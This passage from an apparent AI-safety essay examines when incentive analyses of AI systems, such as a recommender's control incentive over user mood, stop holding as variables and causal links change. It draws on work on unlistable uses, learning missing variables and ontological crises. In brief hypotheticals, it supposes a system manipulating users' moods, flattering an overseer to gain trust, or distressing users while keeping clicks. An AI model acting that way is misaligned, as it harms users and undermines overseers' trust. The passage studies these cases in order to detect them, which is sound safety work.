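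A correct verdict can also become false later. Suppose clicks depend only on opinions, so the recommender has no control incentive on mood. The site then adds a button for instant purchases, which users press more when they are in a certain mood, and starts to count purchases in the system's utility. If utility becomes $U = O + 0.1M$, giving mood the value it would have had under $D = 0$ lowers utility by 0.1. This small effect is enough for a control incentive, and it requires only a new arrow in the diagram, not a new variable. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams.

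### Uses that nobody can list

An analyst can repair each of these diagrams after thinking of the missing variable or arrow. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue that this is sometimes impossible in advance. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, are concerned with biological evolution, but they extend the argument to technology. It has four premises:

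1. Every physical object has many causal features, and any of them may turn out to be useful for something.
2. The number of uses is indefinite. In 1265, nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection, and nobody knows what people will do with one in the next thousand years.
3. The uses have no natural order, so there is no rule for going from one to the next.
4. Nobody can deduce a new use from the old ones. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not imply that its corners can crack coconuts.

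A new use can make a new variable relevant. Kauffman and Roli's main biological example is the swim bladder, which they say probably evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Once a lung contained both air and water, it could help a fish sense its buoyancy, and the ratio of air to water began to matter for survival. Roli and Kauffman (2020), in *Emergence of Organisms*, imagine a floor-sweeping robot that gets a dent in an accident. The dent happens to fit bumps on the floor near the charging sockets, so the robot now recharges sooner. Before the accident, an engineer listing the variables that affect the robot's performance would have had no reason to include the shape of that part of its casing.

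Kauffman and Roli (2021) conclude that nobody can write down in advance the space of possibilities in which evolution takes place. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) had already argued, in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, that no algorithm could list the uses of an object. Kauffman and Roli add that set theory does not apply to these uses, because nobody can prove whether two objects have the same set of uses. This does not seem to follow. No algorithm can list all the computer programs that run forever, yet those programs form a well-defined set. The claim that nobody can list the uses in advance does not depend on the claim about set theory.

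One objection is that a sufficiently detailed description of the universe would include every future use. Kauffman and Roli reply that finding such a description requires already knowing which quantities are relevant, and that explanations in evolution go from the whole organism to its parts. A more modest objection is that an approximate theory might be good enough. They answer that without knowing what could happen, one cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes or estimate the error. If they are right, nobody writing a safety case could justify a figure such as "95% likely to include every relevant variable".

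In *The world beyond physics*, Succi (2022) thinks that Kauffman underestimates physics. Physicists often describe an enormous system by a few collective variables, as one might describe a flock of birds by the motion of a few large groups. Succi argues that such variables can bring physics closer to biology without a space of possibilities that grows over time. But Succi says that choosing them almost always loses information and is partly an art, so an analyst would still need to find the right ones.

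*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) gives the most precise response. It distinguishes listing the possible variables from knowing which of them will matter. A summary of a system groups its detailed states, and a finite number of states can be grouped in only finitely many ways. Four users, for example, can be grouped in 15 ways. A finite deterministic system also eventually repeats itself, so one could in principle follow it until then and record every variable that became relevant, although this would take far too long for a large system.

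An infinite system can have more groupings than an infinite list could contain. But most of them are meaningless, and a complete list of the relevant variables may exist once someone has chosen what to predict. Palessandro's example has one visible bit and an endless row of hidden bits. At each step, the system copies at most one hidden bit into the visible one. If it copies bits 2, 5 and 2 over the next three steps, predicting the visible bit requires only its present value and hidden bits 2 and 5. A list of the visible bit and all the hidden bits therefore includes, from the start, every variable that could ever be relevant to the prediction.

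How the system selects hidden bits determines whether anyone can tell which ones will become relevant. If it copies them in order, this is easy to tell. But the selection can depend on a computation, so that each hidden bit becomes relevant only if a particular program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. So even an analyst who has a complete list of variables and fully knows the system's rules may be unable to say which variables will eventually matter. The analyst can still work out which ones matter at any particular time. This suggests giving incentive verdicts an expiry date, though few analysts will know a real system's rules this well.

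The argument that uses can't all be listed also weakens some findings that an incentive is absent more than others. New uses mostly give the system new ways to influence things, such as flattery to influence an overseer's trust, rather than new links from those things to its utility. If the designers have made utility independent of the user's mood, a new way of changing mood creates no incentive to use it. A finding that relies only on the system having no way to change people's moods is much weaker. The purchase button shows that the link to utility can change too, but designers usually have more control over what they reward than over what a system might discover.

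### Learning that a variable is missing

*Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) presents an agent that starts without some of the variables it needs. It learns an influence diagram, including which variables belong in it, from its own trials and an expert's advice. The motivating example is an agent that prescribes a drug without knowing that a certain gene makes the drug harmful. A pharmacologist objects, and the agent has to add the gene to a model it has already spent a long time learning.

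In each trial, the agent observes the situation, acts, receives a reward and updates its estimates of which variables depend on which. Four events can reveal that something is missing:

1. The agent has performed badly for some time. The expert names a better action, which may be one that the agent did not know about.
2. Two pieces of advice conflict. For example, the expert prefers one drug for the first patient and another for the second, although the patients look identical to the agent. The agent asks which variable differed between them.
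3. No reward function over the known variables fits the rewards received so far. The agent asks what else affects the reward.
4. The agent has learned that a variable matters, but the variable affects nothing in any diagram that the agent considers reasonable. The agent asks what it affects directly.

When the agent discovers a new variable such as the gene, it discards its old trials, which did not record that variable, but keeps its conclusions as a starting point. Suppose it was 80% confident that the disease depended only on the drug. With the settings used in the experiments, it would now give about 72% to the drug alone and 8% to the drug and the gene together, then update these probabilities with new data. If it discovers a new action instead, it keeps the old trials, because it cannot have taken an action it did not know about.

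Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's expected loss, compared with the best policy, eventually falls to a level that the expert tolerates. The proof assumes that the expert is cooperative and never wrong, and that the agent does not rule out any possible diagram too early. They also tested the agent on simulated problems with 12, 24 and 36 variables. It began with one action and one outcome and had 5,000 trials. It learned the best policy in every problem, faster than a version that discarded its conclusions whenever it discovered something new. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) extends the approach to sequences of decisions.

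An incentive analyst could use the same events as warnings that a diagram is incomplete. If users who look identical in the diagram react differently to the same posts, a variable may be missing. The analyst would need a statistical test instead of a single contradiction, because clicks are noisy, whereas the agent's reward depends only on the state. The analyst would also have to run experiments to check the direction of the arrows, since a diagram can predict rewards well even if some of its arrows aren't causal.

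The expert speaks up only when the agent loses reward, which is a more serious problem. With a more tolerant expert, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy, because the expert never mentioned the last few actions, which would have added only a little reward. If a recommender rewarded for clicks distressed its users without losing clicks, the expert would never mention the distress. For incentive analysis, the expert would have to speak up when people are harmed. The expert also knows the full diagram from the start, and if Kauffman and Roli are right, nobody does in an open-ended environment. A group of users and auditors who each notice different problems might be a more realistic substitute.

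### Carrying a concern over to new variables

When the variables change, the analyst also has to work out what the old ones correspond to in the new set, if anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies the same problem for an agent's goals when its ontology, or model of what states the world can be in, changes. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the motion of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with a quantum model that does not mention atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

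De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into probabilities for several old states, and to value the new state accordingly. Let $\phi$ be the translation from new to old, and let $\phi^{-1}$ be one from old to new, which need not be an exact inverse. Write $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ for how action $x$ changes the state in the old and new models, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ for what the agent sees in each state. A good translation should satisfy

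$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad A_0\, \phi \approx A_1,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. In words, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give roughly what the new model predicts.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search found this translation:

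| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right-hand end gets a value of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as hoped. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the result would be less clear, with the new fourth cell worth 1 and the middle cell about ½.

An analyst could translate a concern such as "the user's opinion" in the same way, then ask whether the system has a control incentive on the translated variable. Intermediate values like the ½ would show where the old concept no longer settles the question and a person has to decide. But de Blanc's method requires the agent's senses and actions to stay the same, and new actions often reveal new variables. De Blanc also says the method is impractical for large models. It works best when the new model closely resembles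 the old one, but analysts need the least help in those cases.

### Changing arrows and changing objects

Some recent methods deal with a narrower kind of change. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the variables stay the same, but the arrows between them appear and disappear depending on the state. For example, pushing a door opens it unless the door is locked. The model contains several causal graphs and a rule for which graph applies in each state. The agent seeks out states where it is unsure about the arrows, then intervenes on variables to test those arrows.

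Zhao and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the grouping of states, though not the groups' names, even if it allows for more groups than exist. Their proof assumes that a single graph learned from all the data together would contain every arrow active in any sampled state. The learner can determine an arrow's direction only with an intervention on exactly one of the two variables the arrow joins. In simulated tests with unfamiliar states, the method predicted outcomes correctly 63% of the time in the best case, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. In the five other cases, its lead was 1 to 2.5 percentage points, less than the reported variation.

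This could help with the purchase button. If the site shows the button only on some days, the learner could find one graph in which mood affects utility and another in which it does not. An analyst could then combine the arrows from both graphs and apply the path test. If the combined graph contains no path, the finding of no control incentive holds in every state that the data cover. The test might sometimes find a path that never exists in practice, because it could join arrows that are never active at the same time. It would still miss any arrow that had not yet appeared, and the method cannot add a variable to its list.

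Methods based on objects allow more to change. *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) describes one that represents a scene as a collection of objects and separates features that stay the same, such as colour, from features that change. Another groups parts of a scene by the hidden actions that affect them. Wang tested it on a grid world with four agents and tried different numbers of groups, so someone still has to choose the number. Lippe also proposes describing scenes by their objects, so that a learner can cope with combinations it has never seen.

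An incentive analyst may not need a new diagram for each new user or post. If the model has learned how posts affect one user's mood, it can apply the same arrows to the next user, and the analyst can reuse the verdict if the same relationships hold. Most changes on a site are probably of this kind. A feature like the voice rooms is harder to handle because the model has no variable like users' sense of belonging, so a person or an algorithm still has to identify it as relevant.
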